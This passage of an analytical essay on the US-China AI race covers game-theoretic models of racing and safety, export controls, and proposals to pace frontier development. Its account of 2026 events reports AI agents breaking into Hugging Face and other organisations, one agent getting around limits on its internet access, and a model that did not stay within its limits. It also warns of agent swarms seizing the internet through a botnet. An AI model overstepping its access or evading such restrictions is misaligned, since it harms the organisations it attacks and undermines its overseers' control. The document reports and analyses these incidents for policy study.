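China would lose chips as well, because the Nvidia products its companies buy and rent also come from TSMC's factories. American export controls reduce that loss, since the less advanced computing China gets from Taiwan, and the more it makes at home, the less it would lose if production halted. The controls therefore weaken one of Beijing's reasons for leaving the factories alone, although China would still have to fear sanctions, a failed invasion and a war with the United States.

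Nuclear deterrence also protects Taiwan less reliably than it protects either superpower. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so its safety depends partly on how much risk the United States would accept to defend it. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. He thinks better AI could help China find and hit American forces in the western Pacific early in a war. But he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers expose themselves as they advance, and an army crossing a strait would be very exposed.

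Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, and chips are unlikely to be its main reason for invading. Rendall and colleagues argue, more plausibly, that a race would make a crisis more likely to turn into a war. Chinese leaders who expected to be much weaker in two years would have less reason to let a crisis pass. Mueller points out that once a war had begun, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had played no part in starting the war.

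Building more chip factories in the United States would make Taiwan a less useful target for anyone trying to slow American AI. But it would take years, and it might make Washington less willing to defend the island. If Beijing believed Washington was less willing, the new factories could make an invasion more likely.

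## Why competitors cut back on safety

A country that fears coming second can let its own developers take more risks instead of attacking its rival. Developers lose time when they test a model for months before release or stop training to find out why it misbehaved, and if a rival is close behind, they could lose first place. But if an AI system escaped human control, the harm would spread beyond the company or country that built it, so each competitor gets the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the danger.

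Firms have some incentive to cut back on safety even without a race. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a firm can profit from using AI agents whose work nobody has checked, while everyone bears the risk. Rivalry adds pressure. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They also expect developers who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, in which case the most confident developer may determine how fast the others move.

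### The winner's choice sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

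A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while losing is worth only 0.4, so it cuts its precautions and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety level to 0.6. The follower would then need to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more than losing. The leader wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. The general rule is:

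winner's safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If enmity were 1, the same leader would choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent. If enmity were 0.3 or less, it could choose complete safety. Two equally skilled teams would drop all their precautions, however mild their rivalry.

The table shows the average chance of disaster that the model's formulas give for teams whose skill is a random number between 0 and 1.

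| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in every case. Adding more teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

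Surprisingly, a race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A leader that knows a rival is right behind will cut its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position gains less, on average, from taking the same risk.

The percentages depend on harsh assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level only once, and every precaution slows the team down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since most customers want an AI agent that follows its instructions. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect.

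Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of volunteers played a game in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned players more, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

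Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions failed. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the results need repeating. Unsafe moves also endangered only the player who made them, so the game left out the shared danger that makes an AI race worrying.

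### When restraint pays

Unlike the teams in the older model, companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. Safety, which includes both research on controlling AI and how well institutions have prepared for it, advances at its own speed, *g*, which is less than 1.

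Once the better of the two firms' models exceeds what safety work can handle, and only then, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which such disasters occur. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's does. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race, and more slowly but without the danger of a disaster if both pace themselves by moving at the same speed as safety work.

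Whether restraint can last depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | The firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, but a race at full speed can't |

Suppose α is 10 percent a month, β is 6 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is flat, meaning it stays the same however far the models get ahead of safety. Profits then grow by 4 percent a month if the firms race together and by 2 percent if they pace together. Racing adds 2 percentage points a month, so the firms do better by pacing together once the hazard is more than 2 percent a month (in the formula, 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02).

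The upper threshold in this example is 5 percent a month. Between the lower threshold and this one, a firm with a small lead could slow down and keep the best model within safe limits until its rival caught up. Both firms would gain if the rival then slowed down too, but if it kept racing, the leader would have given up its lead for a brief period of safety. Above 5 percent, even that brief period is worth giving up the lead.

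These hazards are high by ordinary standards. A hazard of 2 percent a month means about a 21 percent chance of disaster within a year, and firms with more to gain from advancing would tolerate an even higher hazard. Fear of lost profits alone is therefore unlikely to restrain a fast-growing industry unless its leaders think disaster is quite likely. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge.

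Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that slow down to match it give up less growth. If safety research in the example advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 2.5 percent a month.

A country that wants to stay ahead may dislike this kind of restraint, because the leader stops or slows while the follower keeps going at full speed, and they move on together only once they are level. Restraint is easier to begin early. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader won't wait, because it would lose too much growth and the existing models would stay dangerous while it waited.

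### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies often have better models than the ones they sell, so a firm that had agreed to go slowly could race in secret. By the time its rival noticed, the firm would have a lead that was hard to close. Fudenberg and Koh show that when hazards are intermediate, restraint breaks down if progress stays hidden for too long.

In the example above, suppose that the hazard is 2.5 percent a month and that firms value profits 5 percent less for each month of delay. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing can last only if each firm sees the other's progress within about five and a half months. If the hazard were below 2 percent a month, pacing would fail even if each firm saw the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, inside the laboratories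 to report on models before release.

This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest, but Armstrong and colleagues give each team only one decision, so a team can use information about its rivals only to work out how much risk it has to take. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain, and to punish the rival by racing if it isn't.

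The effect of openness about progress depends on whether competitors are already holding back. If they aren't, news of a rival's advance is likely to speed everyone up, as Anthropic's Mythos did in China. Once they are holding back, secrecy is a greater threat than openness. Racing itself encourages secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and secrecy also makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

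### How much competition might add to the risk

Li Gan, the economist behind the leader-follower model, has also tried to estimate how much danger competition adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three laboratories advancing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize.

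Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a laboratory would accept it. Let *N* be the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ the strength of the advantage from arriving a month earlier. Then:

required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

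With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a prize worth half of what is at stake, a laboratory would demand a reduction of about 8.3 percent before accepting the delay. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, the laboratories would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percent. One of them will win the prize in any case, so as a group they have no reason to hurry for it.

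| | Share of compute spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory slows down alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

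None of these figures is a forecast. The 75 percent starting risk comes from a scenario by AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that the commercial prize is really that powerful. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the prize accounts for less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating its share. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5 to 10 percent.

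The 69-month figure also depends on the generous assumption that the laboratories' compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as large by the end. Without that growth, research on more capable models would not finish within six years, because it almost stops when it gets only 0.06 percent of compute. Companies that had almost stopped developing new models might not buy so many chips. A delay of up to a year is easier to imagine, and even that would reduce the risk by more than a third in Gan's scenario.

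Devoting more compute to safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but laboratories would offset part of the gain by racing faster. If each raised safety's share of its compute from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent.

### Sharing every discovery

Gan also finds that complete openness would remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead, so faster research would no longer improve a laboratory's chance of winning the prize.

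Openness would also fix the mismatch between benefit and danger. When three laboratories work separately, each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they share everything, each laboratory's research brings them all forward by only a third as much, so the benefit also falls to a third. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule even if nobody imposed it.

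Partial openness could instead reduce safety. In the older model, sharing discoveries would bring teams level, and level teams drop all their precautions because each can still win by cutting corners. Gan avoids this result by assuming that no laboratory can get a head start and that the share of compute devoted to safety is fixed. In practice, companies with the same knowledge could still compete to train and release a model first. Gan accepts that publishing delays, or research that companies kept private, would bring back part of the race.

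The larger problem is that Chinese laboratories can read what American ones publish. In the earlier numerical example, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month, so the follower can never be more than 7.5 months behind. If open publication raised that to half of the gap each month, the limit would fall to two months. Open publication would then calm the race among American companies, but the United States would lose most of its lead over China.

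If American laboratories shared discoveries only with one another, many more people would know each secret, which would make it easier to steal. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model and says only that sharing within one country would need a limit on foreign access.

The same logic would apply less well between countries, even if China's laboratories published everything too, because the United States has more chips and could use a shared discovery sooner. China would give up its secrets without removing America's ability to get ahead.

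### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The finding about hidden progress probably does, since governments are at least as secretive as companies. The finding about enmity probably does too. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but do not include such teams in their model.

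Companies and states gain different things from advancing. Two companies that improve their products may each sell more, but two countries that improve their weapons are not much safer. In the example with two firms, each firm lost 6 percent a month from its rival's progress. If a state lost 9 percent instead, and its own progress were still worth 10, the lower threshold would fall from 2 percent a month to 0.5, while the upper threshold would stay at 5. States would therefore gain from pacing together at much lower levels of danger than companies would, but they could still race because each expected the other to.

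Many people call the race between states a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters claim. If each side would stop as long as it trusted the other to stop, the problem is one of trust and easier to solve. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026) combines both views in one model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this model accounts for what states gain during the race, how much they think they could lose from it, and how soon they expect general AI.

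Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before states preferred a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They measure the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

Take two equally capable states in a race where the loser gets nothing. With fairly little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas give these results:

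| Cost of losing control | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| More than about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser still got 30 percent of the benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A moratorium is therefore more likely when the loser keeps more of the benefit. If one state is far ahead, it may pause whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway, while the follower keeps racing because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

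The calculation shows that a moratorium can serve a state's interests, but not that one is close. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulation, which makes a moratorium look less likely. Two of the moratorium paper's authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

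Unlike a company, a government can impose a common rule on every laboratory in its territory. In Gan's scenario, one company that slows down alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that would result if all three were bound by the same rule. But a national rule does not bind the foreign rival, so a government that solved the problem among its own companies would still face it in competition with the other country.

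### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition is close to what the oldest of these models predicts, since the winner's safety in that model depends on the size of its lead. The withdrawal also supports Gan's argument that a company won't keep a promise to go slowly if its rivals have made no such promise.

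The summer's events fit the theory less well. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

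In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Reuters reported that decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

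Both companies stopped without waiting for their competitors to agree. The simplest version of the theory, in which a developer with a close rival always cuts its precautions, can't explain this.

But the companies were also protecting themselves. A developer whose agents break into other businesses can face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. The models of racing deal with a danger that each competitor mostly passes on to others, whereas much of the harm from these incidents fell on the company responsible. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would also have made it a worse product, since businesses need agents that stay within their limits.

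OpenAI's pauses in August were also short compared with the months that separate the leading laboratories from their followers, so they may have done the company little harm. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint, because it gives rivals a chance to win customers. Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, by late November.

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers another explanation: firms slow down when they believe the hazard is high, and the break-ins gave both companies reason to raise their estimates. If this is why they slowed down, their restraint may fade once they believe they have fixed the faults. There isn't yet enough evidence to distinguish this explanation from ordinary self-protection. The evidence also doesn't show how a company responds when a rival slows down, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents at about the same time.

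On September 29 the two companies joined Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce the risk somewhat if they lead to more safety work. But each company would still gain as much as before from getting ahead.

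## Whether a lead can buy time for safety

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down to be careful without losing first place. This gives people who worry about AI a reason to want the United States to move fast. They would have it build a long lead, stop its models and methods from reaching China, and then slow down before the most dangerous steps, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little human help. The slowdown would give safety researchers months to work, which a lead of only a few weeks would not allow.

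People who make this argument also argue against slowing down right away. If the careful side stops and its rival doesn't, they say, the rival builds the most dangerous systems and the careful side loses its say in how they are built.

### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead if safety required it, using the time for extra work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thought this period would be much less dangerous with a lead of one or two years than with a lead of one or two months. He also wanted laboratories to tighten their security immediately, because theft could wipe out the lead.

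Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to the idea more gradually. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would gain an advantage by moving quickly and denying chips to its adversaries, then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that if China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the strongest AI. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to keep up would depend on how many chips it could get. In both essays, he treated the lead mainly as a source of power for democracies and said little about using it to slow down.

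In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within the next several years, while China was still behind in making frontier chips. He saw no reason to help China's AI industry during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He described the delay to China as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028, that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

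### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to start slowing down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

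Amodei uses "pacing" to mean improving models slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up. He doesn't want companies to stop training them. He would begin by placing independent evaluators inside each laboratory, with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law stood in the way. He would also seek an agreement with China, though he expects that to be much harder.

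The lead determines how much the democracies can slow down if China does not. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. He would therefore restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. He thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

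In November, Amodei made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining a law that would include a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he still wanted to keep the chip controls.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that there is an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the earlier numerical example, the two aims are compatible. If the leader halves its speed, the rival's lag shrinks from six months to four and a half, but if the leader also halves diffusion, the lag grows to nine months.

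Timing is a bigger problem. In the example, a cut in diffusion takes more than ten months to deliver half of its eventual gain, and Amodei fears serious damage within six to twelve months. So the United States would have to start using up its lead well before the new measures had lengthened it.

### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. The best Chinese models trail by only four to nine months, so the plan seems to need a longer lead than the United States has. But this comparison assumes that China would keep its present pace whatever the Americans did.

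ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption. It starts from a lag of about seven months and adds two months for models that American companies hold back. It also cites the think tank IFP's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks Chinese laboratories make up half of it through distillation, though sceptics of distillation would put the share lower. If Chinese laboratories depend this much on American progress, they would slow down when American progress slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American laboratories' compute or methods would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

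*When* the leader slows down also matters. Suppose that in the numerical example the dangerous level is 12 points above the leader's best model, and the leader wants to take two years instead of one to pass it.

| How the leader spends the extra year | Its lead when it passes the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| It doesn't take one | 6 points |
| Stops at once for a year, then goes at full speed | 4.8 points |
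| Goes at half speed throughout | 2.4 points |
| Goes at full speed, then stops for a year just short of the level | None |

A leader that stops early uses up its whole lead but has time to rebuild most of it. If it waits until the last moment to stop, the follower draws level just when both are most dangerous. The drawback of stopping early is that safety researchers have to work with weaker models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

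*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic about the lead. It argues that America's real advantage is in compute, where it leads China by about nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research with less than a third of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as its rival and extend its lead. In either case, it could use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

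This calculation leaves out copying. With twice the research compute, the American laboratory's own research would be about 1.4 times as fast. In the numerical example, a leader with that advantage would end up only about two months ahead, and the follower could catch up in less than three months if the leader halted. More compute makes China unlikely to overtake a slower United States, but it won't preserve a long lead unless the leaks stop.

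Parrack also thinks pacing might reduce overall speed only a little, because accidents cause delays too, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The company also had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though nobody knows how much.

### Leaks during a slowdown

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing or copying models, and sees extra time to improve security as a reason to slow down. But a slowdown also makes theft more damaging. A leader that is still racing starts to pull away again soon after a thief takes its newest model, but one that has paused has nothing newer, so the thief moves ahead through its own research.

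Better defences against distillation will help, but they won't stop it entirely. ChinaTalk points out that a company can hide its model's reasoning but not all of its actions. When a model edits files and tests code on a customer's computer, the customer can record each step. A Chinese laboratory can check which programs work and train its own model on the steps that produced them. A model also needs these skills to help build its successor, so a cautious leader would most want to keep them to itself.

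If leads disappear within months, as Abiri claims, the leader could not save its lead for later. But that would not be a reason to keep racing, because slowing down gives up little if the lead is about to disappear anyway. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research on this is about environmental rules, which aren't meant to slow an industry down, so it provides little evidence about a rule meant to slow AI development.

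### What the extra months might achieve

In Gan's takeoff scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops improving its models for 12 months at the start and uses the freed compute for safety research. A longer pause would let the follower overtake the leader.

The risk falls so far because Gan assumes that safety knowledge protects every later model. A year of safety research at the usual rate makes the leader's later models 64 percent less dangerous. If the leader moves all its capability research into safety, the formula gives a reduction of about 89 percent.

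The length of the pause and the value of the safety work are both assumptions. The 12-month pause is again based on AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a year's delay would cut the leader's own risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the catch-up time is instead between eight and nine months, as the difference in compute suggests, a leader that paused for a year would lose first place.

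Amodei argues that safety researchers would use the time well because the models themselves now offer plenty of evidence about how AI goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed. A leader that raced to build its lead might therefore need some of the extra months to make up for the damage to safety research.

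### How slowing late can raise the risk

Some rules that make the leader safer can make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. These are Gan's results for several policies:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of a catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on better models and 25% on safety | 41% |
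| Spends 2.5% on better models and 5% on safety | 57% |
| Spends 0.85% on better models and 5% on safety | 72% |
| Uses only older models to help with research | 87% |
| Slows down to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |

Without a rival, the ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would cut it to 68 percent. But with a rival, both do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then catches up, and two very dangerous programmes run at once. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

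Fixed limits on research work better because they spread the delay over the whole period, but even these can be too strict. If the leader spends only 0.85 percent of its compute on better models, it takes almost four years to finish, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to race until the last moment and then stop. It also matters for Amodei's proposals, because a speed limit on self-improvement would slow the leader only once its AI was very capable. The limit might still be worthwhile, but the United States would need a large lead by then.

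All the figures in the table assume that the danger ends in both countries when the first one finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to prevent disasters elsewhere. If the follower carries on, its own systems can still cause a catastrophe. In Gan's example of a two-year pause by both countries, the risk after the pause is 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger and 79 percent if both continue to the end.

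Using a lead to work on safety therefore protects the world only if the leader can also stop its rival or make its rival's AI safe. Stopping a nuclear-armed rival would be very hard, for the reasons Fearon gives. The leader could more easily publish its safety methods and hope that China used them. It would give up little by doing so, as long as the methods didn't also make models more capable.

### Would the leader slow down?

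A leader can't use its lead for safety at the right moment unless it knows when that moment has come. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions.

Evaluators inside the laboratories could see much more, but they may not be independent. Bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic would invite its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they publish. David Sacks has noted that METR, one of the most likely evaluators, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

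The leader would also have to be willing to slow down just when its models were becoming most valuable. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is an example of the temptation to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks it also helps Anthropic draw competitors towards safer practices. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his September essay within two days, but none of them said what pace would be too fast.

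The US government had not agreed to slow AI development by the end of 2026, and the White House accord did not limit its pace. Within three days of Amodei's essay, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and he said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Sacks had earlier said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

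The administration therefore wants a lead but has no plan to use it for safety. It also hasn't protected that lead consistently, since it approved H200 sales. An American government that wanted to slow down would still have to decide how much of its lead to give up, and officials who believe every month counts would find it hard to give up any.

### How China might respond

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. It depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive military advantage. But if Chinese leaders believe that too, an American sprint gives them a reason to race harder or to attack before it succeeds. A sprint also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that won would have enough power to threaten its own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better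 to cooperate, and that a lack of trust stands in the way.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei risks creating the conflict he wants to avoid because he never discusses the security dilemma.

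China's reaction to his September essay gives these critics some support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the foreign ministry dismissed such calls as fearmongering, and that the state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

A slower United States would threaten China less. The main provocation is the chip controls meant to make slowing down safe. A plan that relied more on security at American laboratories would probably alarm Beijing less, but it would leave Chinese laboratories with more compute for their own research.

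Amodei argues against stopping altogether on the grounds that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a slowdown short enough to keep the lead, because the United States would still reach each dangerous step first and could decide how to take it. The argument also assumes that the rival would be less careful. That may be true of China, where leading developers reportedly expect American companies to solve the hard safety problems first. But developers with that plan are following the Americans, and they would have less to follow if the Americans slowed down.

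*America First* examines whether the United States could control the pace of AI development without waiting for an agreement with China. It probably could for some months, if it slowed down early and kept its best models from leaking. Once its lead had nearly gone, it would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too.

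## Agreements to slow down together

If the leader pauses alone, the follower keeps advancing and the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, the leader has to restart within 12 months or lose first place. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, so the pause could last for years while both continue their safety research.

Most of the benefit comes from the extra time. A one-year joint pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, while a three-year one leaves 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere.

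They also assume that neither country cheats, though each would have a reason to. A country that kept improving its models in secret while the other stood still could take or extend the lead without racing for it. Gan calls this a breakout and studies when an agreement could prevent one.

### The temptation to cheat

Gan describes the choice as a game between two governments. The table shows what a country gets in each case.

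| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to a country and full control over what follows is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both advance, each gets half the control, so survival and control are together worth 3 to each. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, if both pause, and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1, if both advance. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values for survival and control.

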